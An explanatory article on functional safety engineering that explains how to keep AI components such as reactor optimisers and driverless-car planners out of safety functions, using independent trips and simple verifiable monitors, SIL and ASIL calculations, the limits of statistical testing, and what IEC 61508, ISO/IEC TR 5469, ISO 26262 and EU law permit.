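# Keeping AI out of safety functions: how to separate learned components from simple, verifiable monitors

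## Safety functions and why AI is hard to admit to them

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with automatic protection, such as systems that shut down an overheating chemical reactor or brake a train that has passed a red signal. Engineers have long built these systems from simple parts whose behaviour they can analyse completely. But plants, vehicles and robots increasingly contain AI components, which learn their behaviour from data and which nobody can fully verify against a written specification. Such a component may run a process more efficiently than a conventional controller, or find a cyclist in a camera image, so manufacturers want it even though they cannot prove it safe. One approach is to let the AI component act only under a small monitor that can take over from it, and to base the safety argument on the monitor.

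In a chemical reactor running a heat-releasing reaction, an AI optimiser adjusts the set-points for temperature and feed rate to get more product from less energy. A separate device, the trip, has its own temperature sensors, a small logic unit and a valve. When the temperature passes a fixed limit, the trip closes the valve and stops the feed, whatever the optimiser's output. A driverless car with an independent emergency-braking system is arranged in the same way, although the car is the harder case.

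### Hazards, demands and integrity levels

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reproduces the main definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the hot, pressurised contents of the reactor. A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm, such as the vessel bursting. In the safe state the hazard is under control, which for the reactor means the feed is off and the temperature is falling. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in respect of a specific hazardous event. So a trip against overheating does not count as protection against a leak of toxic gas, for which engineers must specify a separate function.

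Two common protective devices are trips and interlocks. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a trip detects that the plant has left its safe limits and acts to restore it or shut it down, while an interlock blocks a control action that might start a hazard.

A demand is an occasion when a safety function has to act, and the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the function fails on a randomly chosen demand. If the reactor would overheat dangerously once a year, a trip with a pfd of 0.01 cuts the risk by a factor of 100, to about one accident a century. IEC 61508 defines four grades of this performance, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below for functions that seldom have to act come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from a cross-industry group. For functions that act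 often or continuously, the measure is dangerous failures per hour, and those bands come from the instrument maker PR electronics.

| Level | pfd (low demand) | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
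| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

HSE draws the line between the two modes at one demand a year. The scale has no SIL 0. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, every safety function must reach at least SIL 1, which allows no more than one dangerous failure in ten demands. HSE typically assumes that a human operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best. A SIL 3 function must therefore fail at most a tenth as often as the best operator HSE will credit.

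### Random and systematic failures

Hardware such as valves and transmitters fails at random, but manufacturers and operators have recorded the failure rates for decades, so an engineer can calculate a pfd from them. The 61508 Association works through an example of a pressure trip with three transmitters (any two of which can trigger it), duplicated processors, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. With annual testing, the pfd is 0.00129, which gives a risk reduction of 777 and meets SIL 2. A more cautious allowance for faults that affect several transmitters or input modules together lowers the risk reduction to 717. If the annual tests also miss some faults, including 15 percent of those in the valves, it falls to 295.

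The valves account for about four fifths of the original pfd. The electronics that make the decision contribute only about two failures in a million demands, but the calculation counts only breakages. If a programmer has typed the wrong temperature limit into the software of a reactor trip, both processors will miss the same demand. Adding a third processor or replacing one would not help, because every copy has the same fault. Engineers call this a systematic failure. It follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design, or to the way people make or operate the product, can remove it.

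Deterministic software can have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) because the demands it receives vary randomly. Software with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ fails every time it meets certain situations, and those situations make up one in 10,000 demands. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that this probability stays constant over the product's life, whereas the average pfd in IEC 61508 is primarily a hardware measure, which depends on tests and repair times.

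Systematic failures appear to dominate in practice. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44 percent of them primarily to an inadequate specification. Another 20 percent came from changes after commissioning, and 15 percent from design and implementation. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, conceded that the sample was too small for statistical significance, but added that studies of software development also attribute most faults to specification errors. The incidents are old, and none of the figures concern machine learning. Still, if people most often go wrong in specifying what a system should do, machine learning deserves suspicion because it largely does without such a specification.

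### What a trained network lacks

Engineers gain confidence in conventional software by comparing its requirements, specification and code. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide this work into three checks. The first is whether the specification, such as "close the feed valve when two of three sensors read above the limit", satisfies the requirement that the vessel must not burst. The second is whether the program meets the specification in all circumstances. The third is whether anything else in the program, such as an unused part of a software library, is harmless. Each check requires an explicit statement of what the system should do and a person who can follow why the program does it.

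Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, note that IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target. The standard recommends development methods instead. They think the demonstration should be routine, but know of very few cases where anyone has done it adequately.

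These checks are hard to apply to a trained network. A requirement such as "detect pedestrians" may exist, but no engineer can write down which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians, which is why machine learning is used. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes such functions as "less specification-driven" and lists the lack of a prior specification among the obstacles to verification. The difficulty lies in the learned model. Engineers can use the usual methods to review the program libraries that run it, and may find no faults, but that review does not show whether the network recognises a pedestrian in the rain.

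Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights so that the network gives good answers on its examples. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the hope is that it will then work on all similar examples, but no strong methods exist to guarantee this. ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds that common cases in the data can steer a model away from rarer but real ones. This may make an optimiser slightly less efficient, but it is a serious defect in a safety function, because reactors are designed so that they rarely come close to overheating.

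### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Enough trials could perhaps show that a network is safe even if nobody can explain why it is. A system that fails each demand independently with probability *p* survives *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the pfd is below *p*, the tester needs a failure-free run long enough that such a system would survive it at most 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

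Ladkin and Littlewood's tables use these multipliers. Showing a pfd of 10⁻² takes 300 demands without failure, and showing 10⁻⁴, the threshold of SIL 4, takes 30,000. The same rule applies to continuous operation. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, roughly what civil aviation needs for catastrophic failures, takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby use a weaker criterion, under which *n* hours without failure give only even odds of another *n*, and still get 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running in parallel. They also think it plausible that the public will want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would put the requirement for cars in the same range as that for aircraft or beyond it.

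The lowest safety integrity levels require fewer tests. Three hundred demands are easy to run in a simulator and would, on paper, carry a network into SIL 2. But the formula holds only if the tests miss no failures and future inputs follow the same distribution as the tested ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical, not merely similar. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. An operating history without that combination is no evidence of how the software will behave at a new site where it occasionally occurs. In another case, developers had assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

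Both running examples have trouble meeting these conditions. A reactor trip that faces one real demand a year would take 30,000 years to collect the required 30,000 demands, so the tester must use artificial demands and argue that they resemble real ones. A car meets plenty of traffic, but nobody can show that it will face the same mix of situations next year as it did last year.

Aircraft do meet their safety targets, and their certification starts with an examination of the design. If that examination leaves assessors 95 percent confident that the system contains no faults, then, in a calculation that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, *n* hours without failure support an expectation of about ten times *n* more. The manufacturer can therefore gather evidence in stages. Ten thousand hours of testing can support the first 100,000 hours of service, and that service supports the next period. The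 safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised this kind of bootstrapping when it rests only on test results and accumulating experience, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby he accepts it when it is founded on justified prior confidence. Assessors have no comparable understanding of an opaque network from which to draw that confidence, so they must rely on hours of testing alone.

### Control, protection and the use of simplicity

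The alternative is to make the AI component's failures tolerable instead of trying to prove the component safe. In the basic pattern, the AI component performs the task while a monitor checks its actions, or the state of the equipment, against limits that engineers have set. When the monitor finds a violation, a fallback takes over, which may be a closing valve, a brake or a simpler controller. The monitor and the fallback together form the guard, and the designer concentrates on verifying the guard.

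The process industry separated control from protection before neural networks were a concern. Brazendale reports that refineries used computers for many years but kept them out of direct safety roles until shortly before 1995 because of doubts about their reliability. Relief valves and relay-based trips provided the protection. Brazendale describes the separation as good practice. Summers explains in *The evolution of plant automation* that the two systems are separate because the control system is meant to meet production and quality targets, while the safety system is meant to protect people, the environment and assets. Summers argues that improvements in control computers don't justify giving both jobs to one computer.

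The split also means that the safety case doesn't rely on control engineers' optimism about their system. Under the draft of IEC 61508 that Brazendale outlined, nobody could assume that an ordinary control system causes fewer than one demand on the protective system in ten years unless the control system had been qualified under the standard. However well an unqualified reactor optimiser performed, the trip would still have to be good enough to handle one dangerous excursion a decade. The split works only if whatever disables the optimiser doesn't also disable the trip, so HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of control systems, including in their power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures. HSE also prefers simple technical solutions to complex ones.

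A more general version came from computer science. Sha (2001), in *IEEE Software*, questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust and proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" instead. Sha illustrates this principle with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. The wrapper then checks that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the check fails or a timer runs out, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead. The output is therefore always correct, whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that a human could take the fast program's place.

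Commands to a machine are harder to check than lists, since there may be no way to tell whether a given command is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture lets a command through as long as the resulting state stays within a known stability margin. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated normal flight controller specific to the aircraft, and a secondary one derived from control laws that had been used on the 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise. The fallback has to keep the aircraft flying, whereas a reactor trip can end production because a reactor without feed is safe.

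### Two outlooks on assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby call this way of thinking the "dependability" perspective. Engineers place as little trust as possible in the AI components and guard them with simpler systems, some of which they can assure by conventional means. Proponents of the contrasting "trustworthiness" perspective try to assure the AI itself, through careful training, internal guardrails and automated examination. The two perspectives differ in how much credit the AI gets, meaning how far the safety argument relies on it behaving well. It gets no credit in a pure dependability argument and full credit in a pure trustworthiness argument.

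Bloomfield and Rushby favour the first outlook and criticise adherents of the second for often failing to assess realistically what harm could occur and how much confidence its prevention requires. They also point out that engineers faced the same problem before AI, when they had to use commercial software of unknown origin in critical systems, and responded with similar methods. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they go further, calling the alignment of opaque models intractable and urging engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. The claim of intractability is stronger than the argument supports. The limits of testing and the lack of a specification show that high confidence in a network is out of reach at present, but not that it always will be.

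Their longer report is more accommodating. It presents the two outlooks as ends of a spectrum along which real systems lie, because systems differ in how much perception their guards need. The reactor's trip needs only a thermometer to detect a problem, so its designer can stay at the dependability end and give the optimiser no credit. A guard for a car has to identify what is on the road, which conventional software does poorly. Once the guard contains a learned component, part of the safety argument rests on machine learning again. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby propose nesting the guards, with simpler or different systems monitoring the learned ones, down to a last layer that engineers can verify conventionally.

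## Finding out whether the AI already performs a safety function

A designer who plans to give the AI component no credit must first check that the plant does not already depend on it for safety. The component's name is a poor guide, since suppliers may sell the same kind of model as an optimiser, an adviser or a diagnostic tool. The definition of a safety function does not settle the question either. It covers functions "intended" to achieve or maintain a safe state, and the plant may depend on the reactor's optimiser for safety even if nobody intended it to.

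IEC 61508 covers such cases under its continuous mode of operation. According to the IEC's explanation in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, a safety function in this mode keeps the equipment within its normal safe state, and its dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless something else intervenes. Examples are furnace burner control and fly-by-wire flight controls. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, likewise counts control functions as functional safety if safety depends on them during normal operation. Reviewers should therefore check what else would intervene if the AI component failed dangerously.

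### The worst-output test

An engineer can answer that question one hazard at a time:

1. List the hazardous events that the equipment could cause.
2. For each event, assume that the AI component outputs the worst value it can send, at the worst moment, for as long as it takes to do harm. Sending nothing, or sending the right value too late, also counts as an output.
3. Name the function without AI that still prevents the harm, and trace its sensors, settings, logic and valves to confirm that no AI output enters any of them.
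4. If there is no such function, treat the AI component as performing a safety function. If there is one, estimate how often the AI component will make it act.

The list in step 1 depends on where the engineer draws the boundary of the equipment. Lundteigen warns that a narrow boundary hides interactions, for example when someone analyses a ship's propeller without its engine. For the reactor, the boundary should include the cooling circuit, because an optimiser that saves energy may well cut the coolant.

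IEC 61508 lets an ordinary control system place demands on a safety system without itself counting as safety-related, under four conditions that the IEC summarises in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*. Engineers must allow for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, demonstrate that the control system achieves the rate they allowed for, determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep it separate from every safety-related system. For a conventional control loop, they can list the failure modes, such as a frozen sensor, a stuck valve or a wrong setting entered by a person. Nobody can write such a list for a trained network, so the engineer has to assume it could send any value that the connection allows, including the worst one. If verified conventional code confines the set-point to a fixed range, the engineer has to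 assume only the worst value in that range.

Suppose the reactor's optimiser raises the temperature set-point to its maximum while the feed is at full flow. The trip reads its own sensors and closes the feed valve, so the vessel survives. If the optimiser instead sets the temperature too low, the reaction in some processes slows down, and unreacted material builds up and may later react all at once. Closing the feed valve at that point is too late, because the material is already inside. Unless another device limits the build-up, the optimiser performs the safety function against this event, even though the trip works.

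The driverless car fails the test more often. Independent emergency braking can stop the car if its AI planner drives it towards a stationary lorry. The emergency braking does little if the planner steers into oncoming traffic, and nothing if the planner brakes hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, sorts uses of AI into six levels according to how close the AI comes to the safety function. These levels can be used to record the results. The technical report presents them as an example rather than a requirement. The reactor illustrations below are hypothetical.

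| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration from the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-relevant system, which can make automated decisions with it | A network reads the temperatures and closes the feed valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety-relevant system, but with no automated decisions | A network in the trip looks for signs of a sticking valve and reports them to technicians |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, for a function that can decide automatically | A learning program derives the trip's decision rule, which then runs as fixed code |
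| B2 | Used only to develop the system, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the software that displays faults in the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The optimiser changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, because of sufficient segregation and behaviour control | A model on a separate computer inspects photographs of the packaged product |

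The report also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology, such as a simple linear formula whose coefficients an engineer has set by hand, under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III technology, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III.

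Level and class together determine what the designer has to do. From A1 to C, Class II technology needs its own set of requirements, and the report identified none for Class III when it was published in 2024. At these levels, the model must also finish learning during development. At level D, the class no longer matters. Engineers can apply existing risk reduction concepts to the rest of the system, and the model may keep learning in operation. "Kept out of the safety function" should therefore mean level D, which designers have an incentive to claim.

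Many of these claims probably belong at level C. The report's example of level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Its example of segregation at level D is a software "sandbox" or hypervisor, which stops one program from interfering with another on the same computer. Such a barrier can completely protect the trip's software from the optimiser, but the optimiser still sets the temperature of the vessel that the trip guards, so it can still affect the demand rate on the trip.

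### How an optimiser can multiply accidents without touching the trip

The size of this indirect effect is easy to calculate. For a function that seldom has to act, the accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by the pfd, as Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, set out. Suppose the reactor's trip has a pfd of 10⁻³ and faces 0.05 demands a year, or one in twenty years:

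0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, or one in 20,000 years.

The operator then installs an optimiser that runs the reaction closer to its limit, where the yield is better and small disturbances more often carry the temperature over the line. If it causes 0.5 demands a year, the result is:

0.5 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years.

The trip is unchanged and would still pass every test it passed before. If the plant's owner tolerates one such accident in 10,000 years, the old arrangement met that target and the new one misses it by a factor of five. To meet it again, the trip would need a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which moves it from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The calculation also assumes that the trip handles the optimiser's excursions as well as it handled the old ones, which may not be true if the new ones develop faster.

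If those demands came from failures of an ordinary control system, the original 0.05 would break the limit of about one demand in ten years that Brazendale described. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, sets that limit at 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the American committee for the standard, concedes in a Kenexis podcast that the limit is usually pessimistic about hardware. He still defends it because people often change control loops without formal review.

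The same rate may be too low for an AI optimiser. Analysts use 0.1 a year for a control loop that breaks, but the optimiser in the example causes demands while working as its developers intended. An analysis that lists only "control loop fails" as a cause would miss these demands. IEC 61508 also requires engineers to demonstrate whatever rate they allow for. By the formula *n* ≈ 3/*p*, showing with 95 percent confidence that an optimiser causes fewer than 0.5 demands a year takes six years of operation without a demand, and retraining may invalidate that record.

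### More than one demand a year

A still more aggressive optimiser could trigger demands on the trip more than once a year, which would put it in high-demand mode, where IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour. When demands are frequent, a broken trip will probably be needed before the next test reveals the fault. Almost every dangerous failure then leads to an accident, so extra demands add few accidents. According to an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, the accident rate can't exceed the safety function's rate of dangerous undetected failures.

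This ceiling applies only to breakages. A software fault that makes the system respond wrongly to one kind of excursion can cause an accident at any demand, so its contribution to the accident rate keeps growing with the demand rate.

In high-demand mode, IEC 61511 permits either measure and gives no guidance on the choice. Lundteigen and colleagues illustrate how much the choice matters with a drum that collects gas from equipment under pressure. A safety function with one pressure transmitter, one logic unit and one valve must open the outlet when the pressure gets too high, and a mechanical device backs it up. At two demands a year, the function needs a pfd of 5 × 10⁻³, which is SIL 2. At 20 demands a year, it needs 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3, and the operator would have to test the same hardware about every ten days to achieve this. Testing that often disrupts the plant and wears out the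 devices.

The requirement in failures per hour doesn't change with the demand rate. However, the three devices in the example together have 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour, which is only SIL 1, and the formula doesn't include testing. IEC 61511 also requires a SIL 2 function in high-demand mode to keep working after any one device has failed, whereas one that seldom acts may consist of single devices. An update to the reactor's optimiser could therefore make a second feed valve necessary.

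In another Kenexis episode, Marszal calls the one-year threshold technically wrong and argues that the mode should depend on how often people test the function. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, the 1998 edition of IEC 61508 included such a criterion. If an optimiser causes about one demand a year, it is worth calculating both measures.

### How much the ordinary control system can count for

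When the worst-output test turns up a gap, someone will usually argue that the ordinary control system would catch the problem. IEC 61511 allows this argument within narrow limits. According to Kenexis, a protective function in the ordinary control system may count for a risk reduction factor of at most 10. The analyst may count one such function if the control system itself started the dangerous sequence, and two if something else did.

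Marszal illustrates the rule with a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system may turn the flame down to a minimum and sound an alarm to alert an operator. If a pump outside the control system fails, the owner may count both measures, for a combined factor of 100. If a faulty control loop stops the flow, only one counts, and it probably can't be the flame reduction, because that uses the same flow sensor as the faulty loop. Marszal's fault-tree calculations support a factor of 100 for two functions that share only the central processor, but not 1,000 for three.

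The reactor's owner can use this rule to offset the risk added by the optimiser. A conventional function in the control system could reduce the feed whenever the temperature approaches the trip's limit. If the owner can claim the full factor of 10 for this function, the optimiser's demands on the trip fall from 0.5 to 0.05 a year, and the accident rate returns to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The owner may count only one such function, because the optimiser is part of the control system. The function needs its own temperature sensor, input and output cards and control valve, and the optimiser must not be able to change its settings.

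### Hidden routes into the safety function

In step 3 of the test, the engineer traces settings as well as wires, because an AI component can disable a trip without sending it a command. Suppose a model adjusts the trip's temperature limit to suit each product. At worst, it sets the limit above the temperature at which the vessel bursts, and the trip never acts. The model is therefore part of the safety function at level A1, however simple the trip's logic is. If an engineer instead uses the model during design, checks the proposed limit against the strength of the vessel and enters it in the trip as a fixed value, the use moves to level B1, and the engineer can catch the error.

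AI can also become part of a safety function through sensor data. Plants may use learned filters to remove noise or to estimate quantities that no instrument measures directly. The worst failure is a filter that reports a steady, normal temperature while the real one climbs, because a trip that reads the filtered value will not activate. If the trip reads the raw sensor and only the optimiser uses the filter, the same fault places a demand on the trip but does not stop it from responding.

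A model can be used to hide unimportant alarms during a disturbance, when an alarm system can produce hundreds of messages. But owners often count an operator's response to a particular alarm as a layer of protection, as in the heater. If that layer is assumed to reduce the accident rate by a factor of 10 and the model hides the alarm, the accident rate for that sequence of events rises tenfold. An engineer can prevent this by listing every alarm that the risk analysis relies on and giving the model no control over them.

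A model that schedules maintenance can weaken a safety function without ever touching the running plant. The pfd of a simple trip is roughly its rate of dangerous undetected failures multiplied by half the interval between tests. With the failure rates that Lundteigen and colleagues use for the gas drum, a test every 2,439 hours gives a pfd of 0.005. If the model stretches the interval to a year because the valve has never failed a test, the pfd rises to 0.018 and the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. This triggers no alarm and may go unnoticed until someone repeats the calculation.

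### Advisers in the control room

An AI component that only advises people may still fail the worst-output test, even though a human makes the decision. TR 5469 warns that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because they don't understand why it is being cautious.

A proposal from October 2026 shows how hard advisers are to classify. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an adviser for crews who refuel ships with compressed hydrogen. If gas leaks, a group of neural networks estimates the leakage rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A statistical model then forecasts how the gas will spread and shows the operators a map with confidence bounds, so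 they can act early. An independent emergency shutdown closes the valves automatically once the hydrogen reaches its lower flammability limit, about 4 percent in air.

Flehmig and colleagues assign the adviser to level D because it is independent of the shutdown. Under the worst-output test, the model forecasts that a serious leak will disperse and the operators wait, but the shutdown still acts at the limit, so the adviser does not perform the shutdown's safety function. However, the adviser is meant to let operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469 gives a technique that changes the demand rate as its example of level C. The demand rate could also rise if crews who used to react to the first sensor reading learn to wait for a reassuring forecast.

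The label matters in practice because level D would allow the model to keep learning in service. Flehmig and colleagues mention this advantage but leave such updating out of their design. The forecasts are also still rough, with an average error of about 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen, nearly half the flammability limit. The data come from 32 experiments and simulations of a 5.8-metre channel, not from a ship.

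Language models bring the same problem to more kinds of plant, since they can comment on any fault and recommend any action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should judge the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. A model may recognise that an exothermic reactor has lost cooling and still recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading, breaks a procedure or comes too late. The framework checks each recommendation against a description of the plant, including a simulation of the consequences. A recommendation that fails any essential check is ineligible, however well it does on the others, and advice to hold, verify or escalate can be the right answer. The first release covers a reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues say that passing these tests does not authorise a model's deployment.

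The framework also distinguishes models that may only advise, models that may propose corrective actions for human approval, and models that may act within set limits. These categories describe what the plant's owner has authorised, and practice can drift from them. If an operator approves every proposal within seconds, the approval step no longer provides any protection. The risk analysis may still assume that the operator catches nine errors in ten, even though the operator now depends on the model whose errors they are supposed to catch.

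An engineer can measure whether this has happened. The operator needs readings that have not passed through the model, enough time to compare them with the model's advice, and the authority to refuse it. The engineer can then insert wrong advice into training simulator exercises and count how often operators reject it. Until someone has done this, whoever runs the worst-output test should assume that the operator carries out whatever the model recommends.

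## Checking what standards and regulators allow

A designer who knows which hazards depend on the AI component still has to find out which arrangements an assessor or authority will accept. Standards such as IEC 61508 are voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires them. EU regulations bind manufacturers directly, while papers from regulators mostly describe the evidence an applicant should expect to produce. Several of the most important documents were still in draft in December 2026.

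### AI discouraged inside the safety function

Part 3 of IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010, covers software and grades development techniques for each SIL. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard marks AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and neither recommends it nor advises against it at SIL 1.

Under IEC 61508, a developer may use a technique marked "not recommended" after explaining the reasons during safety planning and agreeing them with the assessor. That agreement would be hard to get for a neural network in a SIL 3 trip. The grade is still weaker than a ban, although some authors treat it as one. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022), for example, describes AI as previously forbidden in industry under the standard.

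The entry is also narrower than its reputation suggests, since its full name is "artificial intelligence – fault correction". Part 7 of the standard, which describes the techniques, is rather favourable to this use of AI. In a passage that Analog Devices quotes, it states that AI can support supervisory actions very efficiently in diverse channels of a system. Its reason is that engineers can derive the rules of such an AI system from the specification and check them against it. That fits the rule-based expert systems of the 1990s, but not a trained network, which has no such rules. Even if the entry were deleted, a network would still face a larger obstacle, because almost every step in the rest of Part 3 presupposes written software requirements that someone can trace, review and test against.

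The third edition of IEC 61508 will change the wording more than the substance. SIST (2025), the Slovenian standards body, circulated a committee draft whose foreword limits all requirements on AI to references to outside guidance. The scope of BSI's draft Part 1, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, uses the technology classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469. The standard would apply in full to Class I, which engineers can develop using existing methods. For Class II, it would apply together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. Part 1 makes no such provision for Class III. The scope of BSI's draft Part 3, *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, lists Classes II and III together without making clear what applies to either.

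Voting on the final texts of Parts 1 and 3 of the new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). Neither part has been published yet. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, projects that follow IEC 61508 use the 2010 edition.

One note in the draft of Part 1 could mislead buyers. It allows a SIL to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including Class III. A chip maker could therefore offer a processor suitable for SIL 3 to run a model that no known method can assure. The rating would cover failures of the processor but not how reliably the model recognises an overheating reactor.

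The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 notes that some international standards explicitly forbid AI, so the designer has to read the sector's standard as well as the general one.

### AI allowed outside the safety function

Most rules allow AI in ordinary control, provided that protection does not depend on it. IEC 61508 allows this under the four conditions described earlier, including separation and a demonstrated dangerous failure rate.

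United States nuclear regulation had a similar principle long before the current interest in AI. General Design Criterion 24, part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) licensing rules for power reactors, requires separation between protection and control systems. If any single component of the control system fails, the remaining protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. This applies whether the control system uses relays or a neural network, and however well it performs.

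Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reaches a similar result by setting goals instead of prescribing technology. The operator must show in a safety case that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. ONR's assessment principles call for safety systems that avoid complexity and fail safely. An operator could in theory argue for a learned component in a protection system under these principles, but would have to explain why a simpler device could not do the job. In 2024, ONR, the NRC and the Canadian regulator jointly published considerations for AI in nuclear applications, advising developers to consider how severe the consequences of a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has.

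iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a more cautious draft European amendment on AI in railways. Its approved uses are mainly non-safety-critical software and help with development, such as drafting documents, prioritising tests and checking code for errors.

Under European law, a component that engineers place outside the safety function may still be a "safety component". The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunctioning endangers health, safety or property. If a separate trip covers every hazard, the reactor's optimiser does not fulfil a safety function, but its malfunction could still endanger people if the trip also failed. The definition does not mention other protective devices, so it leaves open whether the trip keeps the optimiser from being a safety component.

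Under the Act's main route for products, a safety component is high-risk only if one of the listed EU product laws covers the product and requires a third party to assess it. Pressure equipment is on the list, and many reactor vessels need such an assessment. An optimiser supplied as part of the vessel's equipment could therefore be high-risk, whereas the same software bought separately for the plant's control room might not be. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own legislation. A prudent manufacturer would record why the optimiser is not a safety component, citing the results of the worst-output test rather than relying on the name "optimiser".

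The dates have also changed. In the original text of the EU AI Act, the obligations for AI in listed products apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and Parliament and the Council took up the proposal in 2026. A manufacturer should take the date from the current consolidated text, not from guidance written before the amendment.

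The EU's machinery law, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and also covers AI in ordinary control. A control system that has wholly or partly self-evolving behaviour and works with some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times. For a robot arm steered by a learned model, the simplest way to meet the first requirement is a conventional limit on position and speed. The law does not prescribe such a limit, but nobody could show by testing alone that the model will stay within the space.

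### AI allowed under a guard

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has the most explicit rule for putting an unrated component beside a monitor. It defines four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers derive the level from how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. A function that needs none of these levels is labeled QM, for ordinary quality management.

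Under a procedure called decomposition, the engineer can meet one safety requirement with two independent elements and give each a lower level, in these combinations:

| Original requirement | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D and QM; C and A; B and B |
| ASIL C | C and QM; B and A |
| ASIL B | B and QM; A and A |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

The first combination in each row is the one that suits AI. If the requirement "do not hit a stationary vehicle ahead" is ASIL D, the manufacturer can develop the learned planner under ordinary quality management as long as the emergency braking meets ASIL D. The planner's label becomes QM(D). The original level stays in brackets because the engineers must still integrate and test the combined system to ASIL D. The targets for random hardware failures also stay the same.

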